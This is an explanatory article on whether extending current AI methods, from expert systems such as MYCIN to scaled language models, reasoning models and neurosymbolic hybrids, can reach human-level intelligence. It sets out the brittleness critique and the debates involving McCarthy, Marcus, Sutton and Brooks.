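# Whether current AI methods can be extended to human-level intelligence, and the argument that they are too brittle

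## Expert systems, neural networks and the question of whether more of the same is enough

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do what people use their intelligence to do. For most of its history, the field has relied on two kinds of program. An expert system draws conclusions from if-then rules that people have written, while a neural network uses numerical weights that an automatic procedure has adjusted on examples. Researchers have long disagreed about whether simply making either kind larger could enable it to match people at everything they do.

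In lecture slides dated 23 March 2004, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, asked whether more of the same would produce human-level AI (McCarthy, 2004). By this he meant another thousandfold increase in computer speed, bigger neural nets, and more axioms in Cyc, a store of common-sense facts. *CYC* reported that people had written about a million of these axioms by hand (Lenat, 1995). McCarthy answered "No" and added that fundamental new ideas were most likely necessary. The slides almost certainly come from a lecture on human-level AI that he gave at Stanford that day, which is described in an announcement forwarded to a mailing list (Sinderson, 2004, *Towards Human-level AI*).

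Some people have always held that more of the same is enough. Humphrys Computing's *"Not Enough Stuff" arguments in AI* lists what they think is missing: faster machines, larger networks, more data, or the twenty years a person has to grow up. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Korea Times, sums up the current version with the slogan "Scale is all you need". It says that Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, two scientists at the Santa Fe Institute, used the phrase to describe the industry's creed.

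### How an expert system reaches an answer

*What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) explains that to build an expert system, a "knowledge engineer" interviews specialists and tries to put their knowledge into a program. This knowledge often takes the form of production rules, each with a pattern and an action. The program also keeps a database of facts about the current case. *Some Expert System Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) describes how the program compares a rule's pattern with the database, performs the action if the two match, and otherwise tries another rule.

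McCarthy thought such programs were well suited to deciding whether to accept a credit-card purchase. For example, one rule might be "if a shop has had card frauds in the past year, record it as risky", and another "if the shop is risky and the sum is far above the owner's usual spending, ask for identification". If a customer who seldom spends more than 100 dollars tries to spend 900 at a shop with two recent frauds, the first rule matches and adds the fact that the shop is risky. This new fact makes the second rule match, so the program asks for identification. A user can trace the rules backwards to see why it did so.

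The program can hold information only about the kinds of thing its variables can stand for. McCarthy called these kinds its ontology. MYCIN, a medical expert system, had bacteria and antibiotics in its ontology but no doctors, hospitals or deaths. In the card example, a fact about a stolen telephone cannot affect the outcome until somebody adds telephones to the vocabulary and writes rules about them. For an expert system, "more of the same" means more rules and more facts, which people mostly have to supply.

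### Neural networks, training and language models

A neural network could do the same job without any rule about risky shops. Its input is a list of numbers: the transaction amount, the owner's average spending, and the count of recent frauds at the shop. Each unit in the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple fixed function. A common choice of output is max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*), where *x*₁, *x*₂, … are the inputs, *w*₁, *w*₂, … are the weights and *b* is the constant. The units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer produces a number that the bank can read as the probability of fraud.

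The weights start out more or less random, so the network's first outputs are useless. To train the network, the computer runs it on past purchases whose outcome the bank knows and measures the error *L*, the gap between the network's output and the truth. It then calculates how *L* would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers *L*: *w* becomes *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *η* sets the size of the step. After many repetitions, the network may do well on purchases it wasn't trained on. People choose the network's layout, the examples and the measure of error, but training sets the weights, and people usually can't find the reason for an output in them as they can in a chain of rules.

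A language model is a large neural network that applies this procedure to text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that might come next. During training, the error is large when the network has given a low probability to the token that actually came next. To write, the computer picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the network again. Developers usually train the model further, for instance on examples of good answers. For a reasoning model, they also use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, so that the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. More of the same here means more weights, more text and more computing power. Money can buy most of these, which is one reason the question has become much more pressing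 than it was in 2004.

### Human-level AI and brittleness

Judging whether a method can reach human-level AI requires a definition of the term. AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies the prospects of AI, gives the one used in surveys of AI experts in 2016 and 2022: human-level AI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

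This standard is demanding because a machine that falls short on even one task fails it. By the time a machine meets it, that machine will probably be far better than people at many other tasks. AI Impacts also distinguishes a machine that can reproduce human work at any price from one that can do so at the price of human labour, and the survey's definition requires the second. The difference matters because a system that did a clerk's work for ten billion dollars a year would settle most of the scientific argument but change few labour markets.

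The standard also concerns only performance. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* leaves out arguments that a machine might do everything people do yet lack some inner feature, such as consciousness. The reason, taken from the philosopher David Chalmers, is that such a machine would still transform the world.

Critics of current AI methods most often object that they are brittle. In a 1984 lecture, McCarthy called expert systems brittle because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually give no sign when they have passed their limits. The idea also applies to neural networks if training examples take the place of the designers' plans. In general, a system is brittle if its competence drops sharply, often without warning, in situations that its builders or its training data did not cover. Ordinary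 mistakes, which people also make, do not count as brittleness. A brittle system may be excellent on one case and useless on another that a person would hardly distinguish from it.

McCarthy, in *From Here to Human-Level AI*, traced the fault to people deciding, before a program runs, which phenomena it will take into account. Everyday life has no such limit, he argued, and he gave the example of an exam question that asks how to find the height of a building with a barometer. The expected method compares the air pressure at the top and the bottom. A student can also drop the barometer and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, lower it on a string, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. Nobody could list beforehand all the knowledge that grading such answers might require. McCarthy thought that every approach to human-level AI would face this difficulty, so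 in *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI* (1998) he set out to describe the remaining tasks independently of method.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

People who doubt that current methods will suffice may be making either of two claims. The incapacity claim is that current methods cannot reach human-level AI, however far anyone extends them. The no-route claim is that nobody now knows how to get from current methods to human-level AI.

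Whether a computer could run a human-level program is a separate question from whether anyone knows how to write one. McCarthy wrote in 2007 that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough for intelligence, if only people knew how to program them. If he was right, the computers of 1977 could have run a human-level program, even though nobody knew how to write it. The same could be true of neural networks today. A network of a kind that engineers can already build might perform at human level with the right weights, even if nobody can say what training would produce them.

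If no extension of current methods can reach human-level intelligence, then nobody can know of one that does. But not knowing of one is poor evidence that none exists. That ignorance can end suddenly, or it could last until the day of success if engineers enlarged a system without knowing what they would get.

Critics do not always make clear which claim they intend. An article in Skeptic stated the no-route claim plainly: "We don't know what to build, much less how to build it." The same article reports the inventor Jeff Hawkins's view that people can build intelligent machines, which is compatible with that claim. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) revived an old complaint by Chollet, an AI researcher, that OpenAI had set back progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, a looser name for roughly the same goal) by five to ten years.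 Such a delay implies that the field took a wrong turn, and perhaps that language models cannot reach AGI, but hardly that no known method can.

Surveys also blur the two claims. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the future of the field, AAAI (2025). According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), a panel of 24 researchers prepared it between summer 2024 and spring 2025, drawing on a survey of the wider community. TechSpot reports that 76 percent of 475 researchers thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that adding computing power and data to current models would lead to AGI. But "unlikely" is weaker than "cannot", and respondents could have chosen it because they thought the methods incapable or merely because they saw no route to AGI. The survey also predates the systems of 2026.

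### The incapacity argument in three premises

Most arguments for the incapacity claim share one form:

1. Human-level AI needs a certain capacity.
2. Current methods lack it.
3. Extending current methods will not supply it.

If all three are true of even one capacity, current methods cannot reach human-level AI.

An opponent can deny the first premise by pointing out that a machine need not do a task the way people do. McCarthy observed in 2007 that chess programs played at grandmaster level with far fewer intellectual mechanisms than a human player has, because they substituted enormous amounts of computation for understanding. Playing chess well evidently does not require every capacity that people need for it. The critic therefore has to show that some task cannot be done with acceptable resources unless the machine does it the way people do.

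The second premise is the one that experiments can test, and most of the published evidence bears on it. The conclusion follows from the first and third premises alone, but the second supports the third. The argument is easiest to get wrong at this step, since a system may lack something today only because it is too small or undertrained. A critic needs some reason to think that the lack will persist.

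One such reason is that the system cannot represent what it would have to learn. McCarthy (1983), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, gave the example of Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned by adjusting numerical parameters. Some of the play that Samuel wanted depended on recognising a certain kind of strategic situation, and no setting of the parameters produced it, so further practice could not help. McCarthy granted that a computer can in principle represent any behaviour, but he worried about finding a form in which a small change in behaviour is also a small change in the representation, so that learning can proceed by small steps. Training a neural network also adjusts numerical parameters, so the worry applies to it directly, though a network with billions of weights has vastly more possible settings than Samuel's program had.

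The history of flight shows that having plenty of one resource can fail to make up for lacking another. In 1903, Samuel Langley's aircraft had an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but it still failed, according to The Korea Times. The article credits the Wrights' success to constant correction. But their machine also had wings and an engine, so whether they extended existing methods or replaced them depends on how one describes what they did.

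### Which capacities critics have named

AI Impacts compiled its catalogue of arguments from works published by 2019. It took "current methods" to mean techniques already known, which require no qualitatively new ideas, and admitted that this was imprecise. Every entry below cites at least one work that the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, wrote or co-wrote. The other authors cited are the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and his co-authors, the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Ernest Davis, the philosopher Jerry Fodor with the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

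| What is missing | The argument, with an illustration where one helps | Cited besides Marcus alone |
|---|---|---|
| Innate knowledge | Intelligence rests on prior knowledge that nobody can feasibly get into a machine by learning, artificial evolution or hand | – |
| Data hunger | Training to human level would take more data than people can produce or collect | – |
| Causal models | A falling barometer precedes a storm but does not bring it about; a system needs models that explain such things | Lake and co-authors; Pearl |
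| Compositionality | Whoever understands "Ann sees Bob" also understands "Bob sees Ann", because the parts combine systematically | Fodor and Pylyshyn; Lake and a co-author |
| Symbolic rules | "Add one" holds for every number, including those absent from the examples; a statistical pattern may not | – |
| Hierarchical structure | Sentences contain phrases that contain further phrases | – |
| Transfer | Someone who can drive a car needs few lessons to drive a van | Lake and co-authors |
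| Common sense | Understanding language and new situations takes everyday knowledge | Brooks; Davis (with Marcus) |

The first two entries name something that must go into a system. Data hunger is an argument about supply, that even if training on enough examples would work, the examples would run out. The other six entries name capacities and fit the three premises directly. These capacities overlap, as AI Impacts acknowledges, since someone with a good causal model of how a car brakes will probably be able to apply it to a van.

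The eight entries are therefore not independent objections, and they don't represent eight separate schools, since Marcus is behind all of them. Not all of these writers made the incapacity claim. AI Impacts included any work that plausibly supported pessimism, whether or not its author drew that conclusion, and took no position on which arguments were good. It separately listed some arguments that reason from track records rather than the three premises, such as Brooks's point that some scientific problems have taken a century or more. These arguments concern how long success might take more than which methods could achieve it.

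The list of shortcomings has since grown. According to the summary in The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the AAAI report found that current systems fall short in long-term planning, continual learning, structured memory of past episodes, causal reasoning and dealing with the real world.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has made a quantitative argument for the third premise. The Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức reported his figures in *"Bố già AI" bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*. A typical large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at 2 megabytes a second, has taken in roughly 100 terabytes through the eyes. Because the quantities are similar, LeCun argues that the important difference is the kind of data. The model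 has only descriptions of the physical world that the child has watched and handled, and on his view more descriptions would not make up for that missing experience.

The byte counts are a weak part of this argument. One moment of vision is much like the next, so 100 terabytes of it may contain far less new information than 100 terabytes of text, and people blind from birth grow up with ordinary intelligence. The point about the kind of data does not depend on the byte counts, but it is strongest against training on text alone. Engineers can also train neural networks on video or on the results of a robot's own movements. Whether LeCun's argument then counts against current methods depends on whether such training is an extension of them or something new.

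## What counts as extending current methods

The third premise of the incapacity argument is that extending current methods will not supply the missing capacity. The doubt about whether training on video counts as extending them affects the whole premise, because people use "extend" in at least four ways. The premise is much easier to defend in some of these senses than in others.

| What "extending" allows | Example | What a critic then has to show |
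|---|---|---|
| The same design with more data and computing power | A language model ten times larger, trained on more text | Size alone will not supply the capacity |
| The same networks with new training | Rewarding a language model for correct answers | No way of training these networks will supply it |
| Networks joined to tools, search, memory or proof checkers | A language model that writes programs and runs them | Nothing that engineers know how to attach will supply it |
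| A new principle of learning | A system that keeps learning from its own experience as it works | Even a new principle will not supply it |

Hardly any critics defend the premise in the last row, because most want a new principle. The serious disagreements are about the first three rows.

### More data and computing power

Confidence in sheer size rests largely on scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the errors of networks of different sizes. Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that a language model's error *L* falls as a power of the computing power *C* that goes into training it:

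*L* = *a* · *C*⁻ᵅ

The constants *a* and *α* come from measurements on smaller training runs. The error *L* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the token that came next. An error of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 percent. Kaplan and colleagues put *α* at about 0.05 for computing power spent efficiently. Ten times the computing power then multiplies the error by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or 0.89, so an error of 2 becomes 1.78. A thousandfold increase, the figure McCarthy had in mind in 2004, reduces it to 1.42, or a typical probability of about 24 percent. Halving the error takes about a million times the computing power.

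These are slow returns, but computing power has grown fast enough to make them matter. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold each year over the last decade. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes five years and a millionfold increase takes ten. The formula also assumes that the network and its training text grow in step with computing power, but text may run short first. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that models will exhaust the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032.

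A scaling law predicts a model's average error but not which abilities the model will gain. If one token in ten thousand depends on correct arithmetic, a model could go from hopeless to perfect on those tokens and its average error would barely change. Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly when the underlying improvement is smooth. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes a ten-step task in about 11 percent of attempts. At 95 percent per step, it succeeds in about 60 percent. Sarma and colleagues report research that found this kind of effect behind some apparent jumps, which disappeared when the researchers scored the models on a continuous scale.

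So the error could keep falling as predicted while some capacity that people need never appeared. And if a model of one size lacks a capacity, that is only weak evidence that the next size up will lack it too. Marcus (2025) declared in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI, after investment of about half a trillion dollars. That was true in February 2025, but it does not show that the next thousandfold increase in scale would fail too.

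In practice, nobody has relied on size alone for long. Genewein and colleagues calculate the yearly growth in "effective compute" by multiplying three factors: about 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10. But the factor of 3 comes from new ideas, mostly small ones, which the calculation treats as equivalent to more hardware. Someone who says that progress has come from scale may mean only the first two factors or all three.

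### Rewarding correct answers

The second row of the table covers the reinforcement learning that turns a language model into a reasoning model. In a common version, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The computer gives the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a calculation or a programming task with tests.
2. The model writes several separate attempts, each with intermediate steps and a final answer.
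3. The checking program gives each attempt a reward *r*, for instance 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The computer subtracts the average reward of the group, *r̄*, from each attempt's reward.
5. It adjusts the weights to make every token in the better-than-average attempts more probable, and every token in the others less probable. Each weight *w* moves by *η* · Σ (*r* − *r̄*) · ∂ ln *p*/∂*w*, where *p* is now the probability of a whole attempt and *η* again sets the size of the step.

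For example, a model might attempt 17 × 24 four times. One attempt splits it into 340 + 68 and gets 408, while the other three are wrong. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. Training on these values makes the model slightly more likely to split a multiplication this way. Over many thousands of problems, it may pick up habits such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working, although nobody wrote these habits down for it.

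The procedure rewards the final answer, so it also reinforces faulty steps that happen to lead to a correct one. If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the average and the weights do not change. The starting model must therefore solve a problem at least occasionally before it can learn to solve it reliably. Critics can reasonably say that such training brings out abilities the model already had, but supporters can answer that a long series of problems, each slightly harder than the last, may take a model well beyond the abilities it started with.

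In the later stages of training, the network keeps its design and still learns through small changes to its weights, but it now learns from which of its attempts succeed instead of from human text. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year these stages have begun to match and overtake the original training on text in computing power used. Much of what is now called "scaling" therefore belongs in the second row.

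### Networks joined to symbolic programs

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind presented in January 2024, is a hybrid system that proves theorems of school geometry at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best pupils. It combines a deduction engine with a language model. The deduction engine is a program in the tradition of expert systems and applies geometrical rules that people wrote, while the language model suggests new points and lines to add to the figure.

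Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle with *AB* = *AC* has equal angles at *B* and *C*. The engine first deduces everything it can from the figure. If it has not reached the goal, the language model proposes an addition, say the midpoint *D* of *BC*. Triangles *ABD* and *ACD* then have three pairs of equal sides, so the engine deduces that they are congruent and that the angles are equal. If the midpoint had not helped, the engine would have tried another suggestion.

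Each half makes up for a weakness of the other. An endless number of points could be added to a figure, and the engine cannot identify the promising ones. The language model can, but it makes mistakes. These mistakes cannot produce a false proof, because only the engine draws conclusions. The developers reported that the engine solved 14 of 30 past Olympiad problems without the language model and 25 with it. They trained the model on about 100 million examples that the engine had generated from random figures, so they needed no human proofs.

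AlphaProof, which the company announced in July 2024, handles other branches of mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. A network proposes steps, a search program explores the most promising ones, and Lean accepts or rejects the result. The network then trains on the accepted proofs, so AlphaProof belongs in both the second and third rows. Such combinations have since become much more common. Genewein and colleagues mention a 2026 batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many formalised in Lean.

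In *Deep Learning* (2018), well before AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof existed, Marcus described neural networks with many layers as "one tool among many" and proposed joining them to symbolic programs. He thought networks were good at classifying perceptual input, and symbolic programs at inference and abstraction. He conceded that symbolic systems had often proved brittle by themselves, but pointed out that their builders had far less data and computing power. AlphaGeometry fits this proposal well. Within days of AlphaProof's announcement, Marcus claimed both systems as examples of the hybrid approach in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024).

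In the same 2018 paper, however, Marcus was doubtful about some researchers' proposal to train networks to predict the next frame of a film, which needs no human labels. He called this useful but expected it to leave the main problems unsolved. Language models learn in essentially this way, with tokens in place of frames, and they have gone much further than his remarks suggested. It is a separate question whether they have solved the problems he listed.

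### The Bitter Lesson and Brooks's reply

The best-known case against building human knowledge into AI systems is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton found the same pattern throughout 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Later the program stops improving, and a more general method overtakes it by using much more computing power.

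Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Some 20 years later, Go programs succeeded in the same way, but also learned from games they played against themselves. In the 1970s, speech recognition programs that used statistics beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that people should build in only general methods for discovering things. He named search and learning as two methods that seem to improve without limit as computing power grows.

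Supporters of ever larger language models often cite the essay, but its conclusion is broader than theirs. It favours search and learning over knowledge built in by hand and is not about any particular network design, so the success of a system without a language model could also support it.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), objecting that people were still applying their ingenuity, but in other parts of the work where they no longer counted it. The image-recognition networks of the time owed much of their success to a human design decision that let them treat an object the same way wherever it appeared in the picture. People also had to choose the training regime and produce the labels. Where they had left something out, the network could fail badly. Brooks cited a network that read a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it as a 45 mile-an-hour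 speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white, but an object's real colour is hard to work out from camera pixels, and the network had not learned to do so.

He also thought there would not be enough computing power. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was slowing, and a self-driving car's computers already drew about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. This objection has held up less well than the first. Companies made up for the slowdown by buying far more chips, as the growth rates above show, although the cost and the demand for power are as large as he feared.

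His point about hidden ingenuity still has force. Genewein and colleagues, who are sympathetic to scaling, note that simply giving a brute-force search more computing power fails on nearly every realistic problem, including chess. The gains come from searching more cleverly. People also choose the problems for reinforcement learning and write many of the programs that check the answers. Sutton could reply that this work helps a machine discover things, whereas a rule about chess openings gives it something people have already discovered. That difference is real, but more computing power still doesn't fully explain what worked.

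### Sutton's doubts about language models

By 2025 Sutton himself had become a critic of language models. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), a podcast interview with Patel, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, not what will happen. An animal acts, sees the consequences and adjusts, but a language model in ordinary use does not, because its weights stay fixed once training ends. He also denied that predicting tokens is a goal in any substantial sense, since the prediction changes nothing in the world.

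This puts Sutton in the fourth row of the table. He wants systems that learn continually from a stream of actions, sensations and rewards. He thinks no amount of prior teaching could replace this, because the world is too large for anyone to teach a machine in advance everything it will need to know about a particular job or customer. McCarthy had used his barometer example to make much the same complaint about expert systems.

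Patel replied that imitation could provide a starting point for learning from experience. Language models had already reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad after training that rewarded correct solutions, and he asked why the approach should not spread to other fields. Sutton thought mathematics was a special case, because a machine can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn the consequences of physical actions by observing them. On starting with imitation, he said that researchers who begin with human knowledge have always ended up locked into it, though he admitted he was speculating about why.

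On this last point Patel has the better argument, at least for now. Reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning can improve a model only if some of its attempts succeed, and a network with random weights would practically never write a correct proof. Training on human text makes those first successes possible. Sutton's stronger objection is that the model's weights are frozen. A model can take in new information during a conversation, but this does not make it better at its job the way six months of work does for an employee. Sutton also called his own essay an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70.

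In *Game over for pure LLMs*, Marcus welcomed Sutton as a convert. Both think larger language models will not be enough, but Marcus wants to build in more structure, while Sutton wants to remove even the human text that models are trained on. According to Scientific American, Sutton told Nature that adding a handcrafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". If either is right, counting prominent sceptics will overstate the support for the other.

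### Whether reasoning models and agents vindicate the critics

Reasoning models and agents (language models that use tools over many steps) have done much that plain language models could not. Both sides of the debate cite these systems as support for their view. They can do so because, as Sarma and colleagues show, people who expect scaling to suffice count tools, document retrieval and written-out reasoning as part of current methods, while many who doubt it list better integration of symbolic reasoning among the innovations still needed.

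Marcus makes the critics' case in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), using the example of Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. The agent's language model is surrounded by an ordinary program that includes a large if-then conditional with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He attributes the agent's quality to this symbolic part and not to scaling. He adds that whenever a language model runs code, symbolic AI does an important part of the work. Critics can also object that if supporters count each addition as a "current method" as soon as it works, no evidence could ever count against the supporters' position.

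The supporters' best answer is that the language model does the difficult part. It decides that a program is needed, writes it and judges the result, while the interpreter that runs the program contains no knowledge of the task. People supplied AlphaGeometry with the rules of geometry, but nobody supplies a coding agent with the rules of the program it has yet to write. Marcus proposed a different division of labour in 2018, in which symbolic systems would take over inference and abstraction. The software surrounding the model is also only part of the explanation for the agents' progress. *November Inflection* (2026), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, credits the leap in late 2025 mainly to a better model, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, in combination with Claude Code, which had already been available for months.

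The critics were right that the first kind of extension, training larger models on more text, would not be enough on its own. But few of the additions it needed required a new idea about what intelligence is, though many critics had predicted that one would be necessary. The evidence therefore supports the third premise on its narrowest reading, and supports it much less on the second and third readings.

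Genewein and colleagues describe a "relatively broad consensus" that current methods, including reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and tools, are insufficient for human-level AI. They assert this consensus without measuring it. They say the missing capabilities include continual learning, much longer working memory and robust decision-making in interactive environments. They consider these "evolutions" of current methods because large groups of researchers are already working on them with the largest models, and they reserve "paradigm shift" for completely new designs or training procedures. Sutton would call continual learning a paradigm shift. Two people could therefore agree on everything a future system contained and still disagree on whether it extended current methods.

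### Prosaic AI and extendible methods

In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used "prosaic AI" to mean human-level AI that people might build without discovering anything fundamentally new about the nature of intelligence. Such a system could still include new training and search methods, new tools and a good deal of clever engineering. By this test, the first three rows of the table would normally qualify and the fourth would not. Like AI Impacts' definition of current methods, the test is vague about which ideas count as fundamentally new, but it makes clear that people could build prosaic AI without understanding why it worked.

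David Chalmers's term "extendible method" concerns what happens after AI reaches human-level intelligence, not whether current methods can get there. In a 2010 paper on the prospect of machines more intelligent than people, he called a method of producing intelligence extendible if people could easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible in this sense, since having more of them does not make them cleverer. A computer program that reached human level through learning probably would be extendible, because its makers could improve the learning.

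Chalmers thus assumed that human-level AI had arrived and asked whether the method behind it would lead further. Whether a method can reach human level is a separate question. Current methods might keep improving without ever reaching human level, or a method might reach it and then stall. Genewein and colleagues mostly discuss the later stage when they ask whether scaling is enough. They suggest that millions of fast copies of a human-level system could together outdo any human organisation, even if no single copy were cleverer than a person. That argument doesn't help show that current methods can reach human level, because if a system lacks a necessary capacity, a million copies of it may all lack it too.

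## Why expert systems fail outside their rules

One project spent about forty years adding rules to an expert system. The reasons to try this approach, and to doubt it, are clearest in MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating blood infections and, later, meningitis.

### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

The credit-card program described earlier worked forwards, from the facts of a purchase to a decision. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, a method called backward chaining. University of Texas' *Rule-Based Expert Systems* reduces it to three instructions for establishing any statement:

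1. If the statement is already in the database, accept it.
2. If some rule has the statement as its conclusion, try to establish that rule's conditions.
3. Otherwise, ask the user.

*Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) traces the start of a consultation with the program MYCIN. Its top rule recommended drugs if the patient had an organism that needed treatment. Under a second rule, an organism needed treatment if it was associated with significant disease. To decide whether the disease was significant, MYCIN tried several more rules, one of which applied to organisms from a part of the body that is normally sterile. No rule could work out where a sample had come from, so MYCIN asked the doctor. For most laboratory results, it instead asked the doctor first and tried its rules only if the doctor did not know.

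Medical evidence is seldom conclusive, so an expert gave each rule a certainty factor from −1 (definitely false) to +1 (definitely true). One rule, with a factor of 0.8, was that an organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria, if it is gram-negative (a result of a staining test), rod-shaped and aerobic. Suppose these three conditions have certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. The program multiplies the lowest, 0.6, by the rule's factor, which gives the conclusion a certainty of 0.48.

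If two rules support the same conclusion with factors *X* and *Y*, the program combines them as follows:

*Z* = *X* + *Y*(1 − *X*)

Two rules with factors of 0.6 and 0.4 give a combined factor of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. The second rule closes 40 percent of the gap between 0.6 and certainty. The order of the rules makes no difference.

This formula treats every rule as a separate piece of evidence. If two rules depend on the same underlying fact, MYCIN counts that fact twice. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, a retrospective chapter on the project, MYCIN's builders admitted that many weak pieces of evidence would eventually push every hypothesis up to 0.99. Thirteen rules with a factor of 0.3 are enough. The builders also said their attempt to justify the numbers with probability theory was flawed. In practice the scheme worked because few rules applied to any one conclusion, and the experts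 found they needed only four or five degrees of strength. But the scheme also meant that a new rule could damage conclusions the old ones had been getting right.

### The 1979 evaluation

MYCIN was very good within its field. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared it with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis, which a physician unfamiliar with its methods had picked from hospital records. MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student prescribed treatment from the same written summary of each case. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged these nine prescriptions and the treatment the patient had actually received, without knowing who had prescribed what or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

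| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists (average) | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Specialist in training | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN only narrowly outscored the best specialist, by 52 favourable ratings to 50, and the overall statistical test shows only that the ten prescribers did not all do equally well. Still, a program with a few hundred rules had matched specialists at a task on which they often disagreed. Yu and colleagues attributed this partly to thoroughness, since MYCIN always checked for a rare disease once someone had entered it.

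The test's design also left out a large part of a doctor's work. Somebody had already examined each patient, decided which findings mattered and written them down. The evaluators judged only the choice of drugs, and no patient was treated on the basis of those choices. MYCIN's builders had meant to test it on hospital wards but never did, and they stopped work on its knowledge base about infections in 1978.

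### The cholera patient

In 1984, McCarthy described a user telling MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines. The program recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy pointed out that the antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely be dead long before then. Cholera kills through loss of fluid, and a doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea as well.

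MYCIN could not have detected the problem because its ontology did not include death. Strictly speaking, it did not include patients either, since the program recorded facts about the current case but could not compare one patient with another. It also did not represent what would happen over time. *Common Sense Knowledge*, part of the same McCarthy lecture, explains that MYCIN's rules went straight from findings to treatment, so it could not predict how penicillin would affect a patient or when he might go home. The doctors who supplied the rules had considered such effects, but only their recommendations went into the program. The cholera case was harder still because it required representing how the drug slowly kills the bacteria while the patient loses fluid. McCarthy knew of no formal system that could conveniently express what people know about simultaneous events.

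A bacterium missing from MYCIN's list caused less trouble, because the program displayed "unrecognized response" and the doctor knew to look elsewhere. With cholera, MYCIN recognised the organism and applied its rules correctly, so nothing looked wrong.

One more rule, telling doctors to replace lost fluids, could fix this failure. But a person first had to think of cholera, see that the advice was deadly and know why. If people have to discover each such gap, the program will encounter many of them before its builders know they exist.

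### Exceptions, and everything that stays the same

Two general difficulties, both of which McCarthy helped to identify, explain why builders can't write the missing rules in advance. The first, the qualification problem, is that almost every useful rule has exceptions, which can have exceptions of their own, and no list of them is complete. In 1985, the AI researcher Douglas Lenat and two colleagues gave the example of a medical system with a rule that if the doctor asks the patient whether he has a symptom and the patient answers yes, the system should conclude that he has it. This rule can fail if the patient lies, misunderstands the question or remembers wrongly, or if the doctor mishears the answer.

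Such a rule seems sensible because human readers fill in what they know about doctors, interviews and embarrassment. Lenat called this apparent good sense a "knowledge illusion". The program has only names for operations and their results, and it would run the same way if every name were a meaningless code.

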